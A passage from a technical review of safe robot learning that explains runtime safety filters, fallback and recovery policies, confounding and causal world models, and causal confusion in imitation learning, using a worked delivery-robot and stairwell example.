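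The proofs also assume that the dynamics stay the same. SOOPER, SBSRL and ActSafe never readmit a model that earlier data excluded. If the robot rules out μ = 0.2 on a dry day and waxing later lowers the floor's friction to that value, the robot will still drive at up to 2.51 m/s, and from that speed it will need 1.6 m to stop. Engineers could discard old data after a while, but the robot would then have to return to the lower speed limit and gather new data before it could use the higher one again.

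Someone also has to supply the numbers in the proofs, such as the bound B, the continuity limit and the size of the noise. The robot can't check B from its own safe data, since B also restricts what happens in places it hasn't visited. Too small a value makes the guarantee false, and too large a value can leave the robot with no policy that passes. Someone has to supply the safe starting policy too. If it comes from a simulator, its safety depends on somebody having correctly bounded the difference between the simulator and the building.

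The theorem applies even less directly to robots that use neural ensembles. Ensembles can be badly miscalibrated, so the plausible set may miss the true dynamics, although Wendl and colleagues found the spread reliable enough in their tests. The race-car results show that the approach can work on a fast physical machine, but they come from eight runs on similar obstacle courses by overlapping teams at ETH Zurich, so they don't establish a failure rate for a robot that spends years near a stairwell.

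## Safety filters and fallback policies at run time

A safety filter checks each proposed action just before the robot carries it out, without changing the robot's policy. It predicts where the action leads and, if the robot could then no longer avoid a failure, substitutes an action from a fallback policy. The proposed action can come from a partly trained neural network, a planner or a person with a joystick.

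### From the failure set to the unsafe set

A filter starts from a failure set, which contains every state that counts as a failure. In the corridor, these are the positions past the edge of the stairwell. The filter must keep the robot out of a larger unsafe set, which also includes every state from which failure is unavoidable. If it only kept the next state out of the failure set, it would act too late, because a robot can be short of the edge and already unable to stop.

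Reachability analysis finds the unsafe set by working backwards from failure. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. For the delivery robot, this can be the distance to the edge. With f(s, a) for the next state, the value function is

$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\right\}.$$

V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will have from state s onward if it acts as safely as possible. If V(s) is negative, s is in the unsafe set. In the corridor the safest action is full braking, so V is the distance to the edge minus the stopping distance. At 2 m/s and 0.8 m from the edge, V is 0.29 m if μ = 0.4 and −0.22 m if μ = 0.2. Because V depends only on the worst moment, later successes can't offset a fall, as they can in ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards.

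The filter predicts the state s′ that follows the proposed action. If V(s′) is above a small margin δ, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it takes the action that maximises V. On the slippery floor, with δ = 0 and a decision every 0.1 s, the robot has to start braking 1.1 m from the edge. SOOPER's switching rule hands over control at the same point, but it compares an expected cost with a budget.

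Computing V exactly requires knowing the dynamics f for every state and action. On a grid with 100 values per variable, a system described by position and speed has 10,000 states, while a walking robot with 17 variables has 10³⁴.

A barrier condition avoids this computation. An engineer proposes a function h that is positive inside a chosen safe region, and the filter accepts an action only if

$$h(f(s,a)) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

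The robot's safety margin h is the distance left to the edge minus the stopping distance for a friction coefficient of μ = 0.2. The robot may use up at most a fraction α of h in one step, so h never falls below zero. Driving at 2 m/s uses up 0.2 m per step. With α = 0.1, this is acceptable only while h is at least 2 m, so the robot starts to slow down about 3 m from the edge. With α = 1, it could wait until 1.2 m from the edge, but would then have to brake fully.

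This check needs the dynamics only at the current state. However, someone has to find h and show that every state in the safe region has an action that satisfies the condition. In the corridor, full braking always satisfies it if μ is at least 0.2. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) note in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* that reachability and barrier methods generally need a model of the dynamics or a known set of states in which the robot can stay safe.

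### Learning a filter from camera images

For a robot arm that pulls a block out of a wooden tower, nobody can write down f or ℓ. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, build on a filter called LatentSafe, which learns both from recordings. An encoder compresses the camera images into a latent state z, a second network predicts the next z, and a classifier trained on labelled recordings recognises failures. Reinforcement learning then approximates V inside the model:

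$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\}.$$

The discount factor γ makes repeated updates converge, but it also gives distant failures less weight. For their robot arms, Seo and colleagues raise γ from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training. A failure ten steps ahead has a weight of about 0.20 at the start of training and 0.999 at the end.

The filter learns from predicted rollouts, so the robot does not have to fail in reality, but wrong predictions can make the filter unsafe. In one simulated example, a car must avoid two regions, and the recordings never show it entering one of them. When a predicted rollout enters that region, the prediction shows the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere in the image. A filter trained on such rollouts learns that driving into the region is safe.

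### UNISafe

Seo and colleagues call their own filter UNISafe. It counts a step as a failure if the model's epistemic uncertainty u about it exceeds a threshold ε:

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where κ is a positive constant. V is then negative wherever the robot can no longer avoid either a known failure or an unfamiliar situation. An alarm that only reported high uncertainty might come when the robot had no familiar action left. UNISafe is meant to intervene while it still has one.

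Taking the worst moment of a rollout also helps with the problem described earlier, that disagreement in latent models can rise briefly and then fall as the predictions drift back to familiar states. Even a brief rise above ε makes V negative. The filter still misses errors that grow without the uncertainty ever reaching ε.

To measure u, UNISafe trains an ensemble of small networks alongside the world model, ten for the simulated car and five for the robot arms. Each predicts the next latent state as a bell curve. The uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged curves minus the average entropy of the single curves, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If K members predict one variable with means $m_k$ and the same noise σ, the formula reduces to

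$$u = -\log\left[\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} \exp\left(-\frac{(m_i-m_j)^2}{4\sigma^2}\right)\right].$$

Suppose three models predict stopping distances of 1.07 m, 1.02 m and 0.97 m. With noise of 3 cm, u is 0.56. With noise of 20 cm, it is only 0.02, although the predictions are the same. The measure therefore depends on how large the disagreement is relative to the noise, whereas the variance of the means ignores the noise.

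The threshold ε is set by conformal prediction. For each calibration run, the researchers find the level that u stays below in 95 per cent of the steps (90 per cent for the real robot). The real robot has 30 calibration runs, and its threshold is the 28th lowest of these levels. In a new run from the same distribution, there is then at least a 90 per cent probability that u stays below ε in at least 90 per cent of the steps. This limits false alarms but does not limit how many dangerous situations the filter misses, because the calibration data contain no examples of unfamiliar situations.

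In a first test with the simulated car, the recordings contained 1,000 safe runs and no failures. The researchers knew the true dynamics, so they could compute the true unsafe set. UNISafe classified 93 per cent of safe states and 95 per cent of unsafe ones correctly. Raising the threshold ε by 0.3 caused the filter to classify more than half of the unsafe states as safe. A filter that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar, not the action leading to it, classified 44 per cent of unsafe states as safe.

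A second test put an obstacle in the middle of the area and added 50 runs of random driving to the recordings, including some that hit the obstacle. LatentSafe misclassified 30 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, and UNISafe 5 per cent. From 181 difficult starting positions, with the car facing the obstacle, UNISafe avoided it 82 per cent of the time and LatentSafe 63 per cent. Over all starting positions the two were about equal, at 97 and 98 per cent. They classified states equally well when the recordings included 500 random runs. Treating unfamiliar situations as failures helps most when the recordings contain few failures, as is usually the case for a robot that must avoid crashing.

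The next task used a simulated Franka arm, a common research robot, which had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The researchers had 3,000 recorded runs, safe and unsafe, and tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Success without failure | Failure | Timed out | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
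| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with LatentSafe, but it replaced about five times as many actions. The version based on plain variance had slightly fewer failures, largely because it often didn't finish the task.

The researchers tested the filters on a real Franka arm playing Jenga, in which a player removes a block from a tower without toppling it. They trained the model on 720 runs, 90 of them failures. They then replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had toppled the tower, this time with a safety filter running. The tower fell in 8 per cent of the replays with UNISafe and 82 per cent with LatentSafe, even though LatentSafe had a more cautious margin δ of 0.2 instead of 0.05.

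This is a large difference on a real machine, but all the runs used the same arrangement of blocks. The replays also don't test whether the filter lets the arm do useful work, since a filter that froze the arm would have done very well. In a separate trial, a person steered the arm with UNISafe running and could still tilt and move blocks carefully. The filter intervened when the movements became erratic.

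### Learning the filter and the policy together

UNISafe learns from a fixed set of recordings, so its familiar region stays the same size. Dyna-SAuR (Eisele et al.) improves the filter, the policy and the world model together. The algorithm first trains the model on initial recordings. It then trains a filter entirely inside the model to avoid both failures and regions where the model is uncertain. Once the filter passes a test, the robot practises its task in the real environment with the filter on. The new data make the model reliable in more places, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

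The filter consists of a limit on the action and a rule that picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one:

$$\min_{a'} \lVert a' - a \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot a' \ge b.$$

A neural network sets this limit afresh in each state. It outputs a vector η shorter than 1, from which the filter computes

$$w = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\eta\rVert_2}, \qquad b = (2\lVert\eta\rVert_2 - 1)\,\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

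Suppose the delivery robot has a single control that runs from −1 for full braking to +1 for full power. An output of η = −0.1 permits everything up to 80 per cent power. An output of −0.9 requires at least 80 per cent braking. The longer η is, the more restrictive the filter. During training, the network receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the robot stays safe and the model's uncertainty stays low, and a large penalty when either condition fails. It also receives a small penalty for the length of η. Without this small penalty, the filter was still safe, but the robot performed its task less well.

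Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal, and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. Over ten runs per task, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the three methods they compared it with. On the cart task, it failed at most once per run. Among the methods with a safety mechanism, it performed best on the cart task and matched the best on the walker task, but a method without one did better on both. Someone has to supply the initial recordings, and the filter's single linear limit on actions is exact only for systems in which the controls enter the dynamics linearly.

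### Recovery policies and backup controllers

The action that maximises V comes from the same model as the check. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, instead train a separate recovery policy on demonstrations of how to get out of trouble. Their method, FARL, is for robots that have already learned a task from people and now improve by trial and error. Before each action, a world model predicts the next H steps under the task policy and adds up the predicted risk C:

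$$C_H = \sum_{i=t}^{t+H} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, C(z_i, a_i).$$

If the total exceeds a limit, the recovery policy acts. The task policy keeps learning, but the world model and the recovery policy stay fixed, because real failures are too rare to retrain them on.

On a real Franka arm, with 50 training episodes per task, FARL learned to push a supposedly fragile object around a wall, push an object past a moving obstacle, and kick a ball without letting it roll out of bounds. It reduced failures, counted in time steps, by an average of 73.1 per cent compared with the same learning algorithm without the safety check. In four simulated tasks the average reduction was 43.6 per cent, but between 879 and 3,393 episodes per task still ended in failure over a million training steps.

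Li and colleagues also report that performance rose by 11.3 per cent on average. That figure matches FARL's improvement from before to after training. By the same calculation, the unprotected algorithm improved by about 15 per cent, though it started from lower scores and ended lower in two of the three tasks. The robot kept improving under the filter, but the results don't show that the filter made it learn faster.

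A person spent 30 to 60 minutes per task demonstrating success, recovery and failure, deliberately steering the arm to cause the failures. This is practical when failure means a ball rolling off a mat, but for the stairwell, engineers would need a padded mock-up or a simulator.

*SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that handles vials and beakers in a chemistry laboratory without a world model. Up to 15 neural networks, each trained to imitate human demonstrations, propose the next movement, and the robot carries out the average. If the proposals differ too much, a slower controller with hand-written rules takes over and completes the task. The variance threshold is the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile of the values in successful runs. To avoid reacting to brief spikes, the robot switches controllers only when eight values exceed the threshold within nine or ten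 steps, in more than two of the arm's seven action components.

Each success rate below comes from 300 simulated runs:

| Task | One policy | Ten policies | Ten policies and backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an object | 75.7% | 93.0% | 99.3% |
| Pick it up and place it | 67.7% | 69.0% | 97.0% |
| Insert a vial into a rack | 21.3% | 55.0% | 67.3% |

The last column uses the best of the three thresholds for each task, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. The improvement also depends on having a capable backup controller. In the insertion task, the robot still dropped the vial or tilted it too far in 23 to 35 per cent of the runs with switching, depending on the settings. Jones and colleagues also ran the pick-and-place task on a real arm but give no success rate.

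The robot makes 50 decisions per second, so the eight high values take at least 0.16 seconds to accumulate. A delivery robot moving at 2 m/s would travel 0.32 m in that time, 40 per cent of its distance to the stairs.

### Rehearsing a policy inside the model

Before the robot moves, FARL checks the risk by running the task policy and the world model in alternation for a few steps. This check seems to be worth the computation. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a network that estimated the risk directly, failures rose by 14 to 92 per cent across the four simulated tasks.

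Engineers can rehearse a whole task in the same way. A video world model predicts the images that the robot's camera would record after each action, the policy responds to them, and a person or a classifier counts the failures. If a policy completes 300 independent rehearsals without a failure, its failure rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That rate applies only inside the model, so its usefulness depends on how well predicted failures match real ones.

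In the simulated car task, LatentSafe learned from the rollouts of an image-based model and called 30 per cent of the truly unsafe states safe. This is indirect evidence that rehearsals in a learned model tend to miss failures. The car that jumped out of the forbidden region suggests why. If the recordings contain no crashes of some kind, the model has no examples to draw on and may generate an ordinary safe scene instead. A predicted failure is therefore a good reason to inspect a policy, but a clean rehearsal is much weaker evidence that the policy is safe, especially in situations that the recordings don't cover.

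### Filters that stop learning

A filter that keeps a robot out of unfamiliar situations also prevents it from learning about them. Seo and colleagues encountered this problem with the simulated car. Once the car had passed the obstacle and left the recorded area, it was safe, but UNISafe would have counted the unfamiliar surroundings as a failure. They used the car's true position to switch off the penalty for unfamiliarity in that area, but a robot with only a camera does not have that information.

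One answer is to let the region grow, as Dyna-SAuR does. On the cart task, the region expanded far beyond the initial recordings and reached the goal. On the walker, it grew less and performance stalled. Eisele and colleagues list exploration with many state variables as a limitation. Seo and colleagues suggest using the filter's uncertainty estimate as a reward for exploration, but they haven't tested this.

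A filter could also check the outcome under each plausible model, as SBSRL does, instead of forbidding all uncertainty. The delivery robot could then still test its brakes far from the stairs.

### When stopping is dangerous

If even the fallback action leads to an unfamiliar situation, UNISafe halts the robot and asks for human help. In the Jenga set-up, the robot carried on when the target block had a different colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the recordings. An arm can usually hold still above a tower without harm, but a drone must use energy to stay in the air, and a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind.

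Engineers can treat stopping as a manoeuvre that must itself remain possible. For a drone, they can include running out of battery in mid-air in the failure set. V then becomes negative once the remaining charge is too low to reach a landing place, and the filter sends the drone back before that happens. Similarly, a car's filter can keep a safe place to pull over within reach.

A backup controller that continues the task avoids the halt but makes the handover risky. Jones and colleagues found that the switch sometimes came at a bad moment, and the backup controller then tipped the object over. Their trigger measures whether the learned policies agree, which doesn't show whether the backup can cope with the current position. A reachability check can test this if it follows the actual backup policy $\pi_b$ instead of the best possible action:

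$$V_b(s) = \min\{\ell(s),\ V_b(f(s,\pi_b(s)))\}.$$

If V_b is negative in the next state, the robot should switch now, while the backup can still succeed. This check again requires a model of what the backup will do to the object.

### Blind spots

A filter can't prevent a failure that its model doesn't predict or flag as uncertain. For example, a filter that assumes μ is at least 0.2 will let the robot brake too late on the spilled drink.

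UNISafe detects such a case only if the spill changes the latent state enough for the ensemble to disagree. Its networks share one encoder, which creates the same weakness as the shared trunk in RWM-U. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even in familiar situations. They give no guarantee for the filter as a whole, and they assume the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbances. SAFE-CHEM had a similar gap. When a vial sat slightly crooked in the rack, the policies could agree closely enough that the backup never took over.

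Information from outside the model can help. Jones and colleagues propose adding force sensors, which could register a crooked vial that the position data don't reveal. FARL's recovery policy draws on human demonstrations. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a planner that searched for an escape inside the world model, failures rose in all four simulated tasks and more than doubled in the ball task. But the recovery policy takes over only after the world model predicts a failure, so it can't help with a danger the model misses.

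## What a causal model adds

If the delivery robot doesn't measure wetness, its stopping distances look noisier than they are. The missing measurement is a bigger problem if wetness also affects how fast people drive, because recorded data can then make the dangerous speed look like the safe one.

### A log in which speed looks safe

Suppose engineers train the robot on a log of 2,000 runs in which people steered it with a joystick. Half the floors were wet. The drivers could see the floor, and they went slowly on 90 per cent of the wet floors and fast on 90 per cent of the dry ones. The log contains the speed of each run and whether the wheels slipped. It has no entry for wetness, which this table adds:

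| Floor | Speed | Runs | Slips | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wet | slow | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| wet | fast | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| dry | slow | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| dry | fast | 900 | 18 | 2% |

Driving fast makes the robot more likely to slip on both wet and dry floors. But the log records 91 slips in 1,000 slow runs and 58 in 1,000 fast ones, so a model that leaves out wetness will predict fewer slips at high speed. A planner that uses this model to avoid slips will therefore drive fast everywhere. The robot will then slip on 40 per cent of its wet-floor runs and 2 per cent of its dry-floor runs, or 21 per cent overall.

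The slow runs look bad because nine out of ten were on wet floors. Wetness is a confounder, a common cause of speed and slipping. A confounder can make two variables correlate even if neither affects the other, and here it is strong enough to reverse the apparent effect of speed.

### Observing a speed and setting it

A structural causal model is a set of equations that says how each variable is produced by its causes. Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*, write each variable as a function of its direct causes and of outside influences U. For the corridor, with W for wetness, X for speed and Y for slipping, this gives

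$$W = f_W(U_W), \qquad X = f_X(W, U_X), \qquad Y = f_Y(W, X, U_Y).$$

An intervention, written do(X = fast), replaces the equation for X with the fixed value "fast" and leaves the other equations alone. Setting the robot's speed doesn't dry the floor, so half the floors are still wet. Observing that a driver went fast is different, because it is evidence that the floor was dry. The two probabilities are

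$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_w P(y \mid x, w)\,P(w \mid x), \qquad P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_w P(y \mid x, w)\,P(w).$$

They use the same slip rates and differ only in how they weight wet and dry floors:

| Speed | Slip rate in the log, P(y \| x) | Slip rate if the robot sets the speed, P(y \| do(x)) |
|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1% = 9.1% | 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5% |
| fast | 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8% | 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21% |

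Statisticians call the calculation in the last column adjusting for wetness. It requires both a record of wetness and some fast runs on wet floors. If the drivers had always slowed down on wet floors, the data would give no way to calculate the 40 per cent figure.

The figures alone don't show that adjusting is right, because the same table supports opposite advice depending on which variable causes which. Suppose the figures were the same, but the first column recorded whether people crowded around the robot, and a slow robot attracted crowds because it spent longer in the corridor. Driving slowly would then really lead to slips 9.1 per cent of the time, since it draws the crowd, and adjusting for crowds would give the wrong answer.

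Structural equations can also answer counterfactual questions about how a particular run would have gone if the robot had acted differently. For example, if a driver went fast and slipped, the chance that they would also have slipped at low speed is 1.9/5.8, or about a third, assuming that every run that slips at low speed would also have slipped at high speed. This assumption is necessary because nobody can repeat the same run at another speed. *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty* (Cannizzaro, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, develops counterfactual explanations of what robots have done.

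### An ensemble agrees on the wrong answer

Disagreement within an ensemble would not reveal this error. Suppose the log has 20,000 runs in the same proportions, and each member learns from its own resample. The members will estimate the slip rate for fast driving at 5.8 per cent, give or take about 0.2 percentage points. The true rate for a robot that sets its own speed is 21 per cent, so the error is about 65 times the disagreement. A longer log would reduce the disagreement but not the error.

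A set of plausible models built from the same log fails in the same way if it assumes that nothing unrecorded affects both speed and slipping. Every model in the set makes fast driving look safer, so a robot that takes an action only when every model predicts that it is safe will favour the wrong speed.

Without that assumption, the log gives only wide bounds on the slip rate when the robot sets the speed. Half the runs were fast, and 5.8 per cent of those slipped, which is 2.9 per cent of all runs. Nobody knows how the slow runs would have gone at high speed. If none of them would have slipped, the rate for do(fast) is 2.9 per cent, and if all would have, it is 52.9 per cent. The same reasoning puts the rate for do(slow) between 4.6 and 54.6 per cent. These ranges overlap almost completely, so more runs of the same kind can't show which speed is safer.

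### Robust agents and causal models

It is less obvious that an agent needs a causal model to cope with change, since it might generalise well in some other way. People often cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem as proof that any good controller must contain a model of what it controls. Richens and Everitt (2024), who prove a more specific result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the 1970 theorem shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial.

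In their setting, an agent observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a utility. Then the environment changes. A change, or shift, can fix a variable at some value, move it by a set amount or remap its values in another way, and the shifts can also be mixed at random. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the changed environment. If its regret is at most δ under every such shift, its policies determine an approximate causal model P′ of the variables that affect utility, with

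$$|P'(v_i \mid pa_i) - P(v_i \mid pa_i)| \le \gamma(\delta),$$

where $pa_i$ are the values of the direct causes of variable i. The bound γ is zero for an optimal agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. With some regret, the recovered model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

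The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The decision does not influence any variable in the environment that affects utility.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, so that some shift changes it.
- The variables include all common causes, although the agent need not observe them.
- Whoever reconstructs the model knows the utility function and can see the agent's policy under each shift.

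It also excludes a vanishingly small set of finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of outcomes but never their average utility.

The proof recovers the causal model by watching the agent change its mind. Suppose the robot must choose a speed before it enters a corridor. Driving fast is worth 5 on a dry floor and −15 on a wet one, and driving slowly is always worth 0. An observer wants to know p, the probability that mopping leaves the floor wet. If somebody mops every time, driving fast is worth 5 − 20p on average. If somebody dries the floor every time, it is worth 5. Now let the floor be mopped with probability q and dried otherwise. Driving fast is worth

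$$q(5 - 20p) + (1-q)\,5 = 5 - 20pq,$$

so an optimal robot switches from fast to slow at q = 1/(4p). If the observer sees the switch at q = 0.417, p must be 0.6. (If p is below 0.25, the robot drives fast even when somebody always mops, and the observer has to mix in a shift that makes the floor wet.) Repeating the test with a floor that nobody mops shows whether mopping affects wetness at all. The proof then works backwards from the causes of utility to the causes of those causes.

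An observer can infer p less precisely from a robot with some regret. If the robot may lose up to 0.5 per decision, it can switch anywhere between q = 0.375 and q = 0.458, so the observer learns only that p lies between 0.55 and 0.67. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables each, and the recovered models became less accurate as regret rose.

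This theorem doesn't cover a braking robot, because the robot's actions change its position and speed, which affect what happens next. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since proved a version in which the agent's actions affect its environment.

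The theorem's robustness requirement is a bigger obstacle to applying it to real machines. The agent has to do well after every local change to every variable, and after every mixture of such changes. A robot that copes with wet floors and dim light falls far short of this, so its success doesn't prove that it has a full causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would need only part of the causal knowledge.

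The theorem also doesn't provide a way to acquire that knowledge. If the training data don't determine which variable causes which, no learning method can use them to produce an agent that is robust to all these shifts. The agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that an observer could reconstruct one from its policies. It may not store the model in any recognisable form or consult it when it acts.

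### General agents and predictive models

A later theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", and choices between such sequences. Its probability of success on each must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Let p now stand for the probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. For n greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat p$ of each such probability, with

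$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n-1}}.$$

The proof uses a kind of bet in which an observer lets the robot choose between two goals. Suppose fast driving makes the robot slip with probability 0.21. The first goal is to make 100 fast runs with at most r slips, and the second is to make them with more than r slips. When r is small, the second goal is easier. Once r reaches 21, the median number of slips, the first goal is at least as easy. A competent robot changes goals around that point, so the observer learns the slip probability to within about 1/n, where n is the number of runs. A robot with a higher failure rate may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

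The theorem says little about rare accidents. With δ = 0.1, the bound allows these errors, in percentage points:

| Longest goal, n | Error for a slip with probability 21% | Error for a fall with probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 19 | 1.5 |
| 101 | 6.1 | 0.47 |
| 1,001 | 1.9 | 0.15 |
| 10,001 | 0.61 | 0.047 |

The error bound for the fall drops below the fall's probability only when n exceeds about 2,200. An agent that reliably achieves goals with 1,000 sub-goals could therefore have a model in which the fall never happens. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn very unlikely transitions, but for a robot beside a stairwell, these transitions may matter most.

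Agents that pursue only immediate goals need no such model. To reach a state in one step, an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful about the transition probabilities can be learned from such an agent's policy.

An experiment with 20 states and 5 actions recovered models from trained agents. The average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had learned to handle. This worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption.

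The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment and that the transition probabilities stay constant. It also assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other, which is false once a robot has broken at the bottom of the stairs. The theorem therefore does not cover hidden wetness, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) addresses the related problem of what such an agent must keep in memory from its history. The 2025 theorem shows that the policy contains the information but does not show that the agent plans with it.

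### What a model of the robot's own actions leaves out

The model in the 2025 theorem predicts what happens after each of the agent's own actions. A full causal model also predicts what happens when something other than the agent changes a variable.

A robot might work on a floor that water makes shiny. A predictive model can give the correct probability that the floor will be both wet and shiny after each of the robot's actions, without containing any information about whether water causes shine or shine causes water. That information matters if a cleaner then polishes the floor, because a model in which water causes shine predicts that the floor stays dry, while a model in which shine causes water predicts more water. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

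The extra knowledge is useful when conditions change. Suppose the robot moves to a building where 80 per cent of floors are wet. With the causal model, it can update P(wet) alone and calculate slip rates of 8.2 per cent for do(slow) and 32.4 per cent for do(fast). If it had stored only the old averages of 5.5 and 21 per cent, it would have to measure both again, and would slip some of the time while doing so. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compared models of one cause and one effect and found that the causal version adapts much faster when the change affects the cause.

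The robot may not know which change has occurred. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) addresses this case by treating each possible change as an intervention. It describes a planner that tracks the probabilities of the possible changes as well as those of the robot's possible current states.

### Does a robot that acts need causal theory?

Gupta and colleagues argue that causal models are essential for robots that have to work in many different places. Recordings with labelled actions are scarce and expensive, so engineers will want to train world models on large amounts of internet video. But the people in those videos chose their actions after judging the situation, as in the drivers' log. A model that captured the causes could also ignore irrelevant details, such as the colour of a cup when predicting whether it will break. In a nursing home, where a robot has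 to touch people, such a model could support finer safety rules than a limit on force.

This position paper has no experiments, and it concedes that standard causal methods fit robots poorly. A camera produces pixels instead of defined variables like "wet". The assumptions behind causal conclusions are often impossible to check, and each new question tends to need its own analysis.

One objection to using a causal model is that a robot already collects interventional data by acting, so it can learn the effects of its actions by ordinary prediction. Gupta and colleagues largely accept this. They call it a misconception that predictive models can't be causal, and say that a model trained on active interventions can have causal properties without an explicit causal theory.

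The objection holds if the robot's choice of action depends only on information that the model also receives. For example, if the robot tosses a coin to choose its speed, wet floors are equally common among slow and fast runs, so P(w | x) equals P(w). The plain average then gives the correct 21 per cent for fast driving, even if nobody records wetness.

However, the robot slips in about 21 of every 100 fast runs while collecting this data, and safe exploration is supposed to limit such slips. If the drivers' log had included wetness, the causal model would have given the same figure before the robot made any runs of its own. For a robot near a stairwell, this seems to be the most practical reason to use a causal model.

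Mixing the robot's own data with recorded data can bring the problem back. Suppose engineers add 100 of the robot's fast runs, with speeds chosen at random, to a log of 10,000 fast runs by human drivers. The pooled slip rate is 601 out of 10,100, or 5.95 per cent, barely above the misleading 5.8 per cent. Engineers have to analyse the robot's own runs separately or give them much more weight.

Even a log made entirely by the robot can be confounded. An older controller may have slowed down whenever the camera detected a shiny floor. If engineers then train a new world model whose latent space discards shine, the log is confounded in the same way as the human one. The same happens if a remote operator takes over on wet floors and the log records only the resulting speed. Cannizzaro addresses such hidden confounders in a planner for robots that can't observe everything, and describes the work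 as the first extension of online planning under partial observability to confounded dynamics.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

A robot that learns by copying people can also mistake an effect of their actions for a cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car that learns from camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The learned policy can predict the driver's braking almost perfectly by checking the light, but on the road it will brake only if the light is already on. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to look for pedestrians instead, and it drives better.

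The robot's previous action can mislead it in the same way as the light. Suppose a person drives the delivery robot for 30 seconds and then brakes for one second, with ten decisions per second. A policy that always repeats the previous command matches the driver on 309 of the 310 decisions, missing only the decision to start braking before the stairs.

De Haan and colleagues demonstrated the effect in simulated control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the policy's input. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy given the previous action predicted held-out actions more accurately but scored worse when it played.

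They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which one policy saw the car's past positions and another did not:

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The policy with more information predicted the recordings better and drove worse, although the collision figures varied widely. Testing on held-out recordings can't reveal the problem, because they contain the same misleading correlation. That correlation disappears only when the policy's own actions replace the driver's.

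Later work studied narrower versions of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on policies that copy the previous action, and *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) identifies misleading inputs by changing a run's starting state. These studies establish how the failure arises in fairly small systems, but they don't show how often it affects robots that learn from today's much larger and more varied sets of demonstrations.

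De Haan and colleagues proposed a different sort of ensemble as a remedy. They trained one network to act under every possible assumption about which inputs cause the expert's actions (2ⁿ assumptions for n inputs). The resulting policies can disagree even where ordinary ensemble members would all rely on the same misleading light. The method chooses between them either by asking the expert what to do in the states where they disagree most or by running them and comparing their rewards. Asking an expert is safer for the delivery robot, because running a policy that waits for the brake light would expose the mistake only when the robot drove over the edge.

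## Learning causal structure by acting

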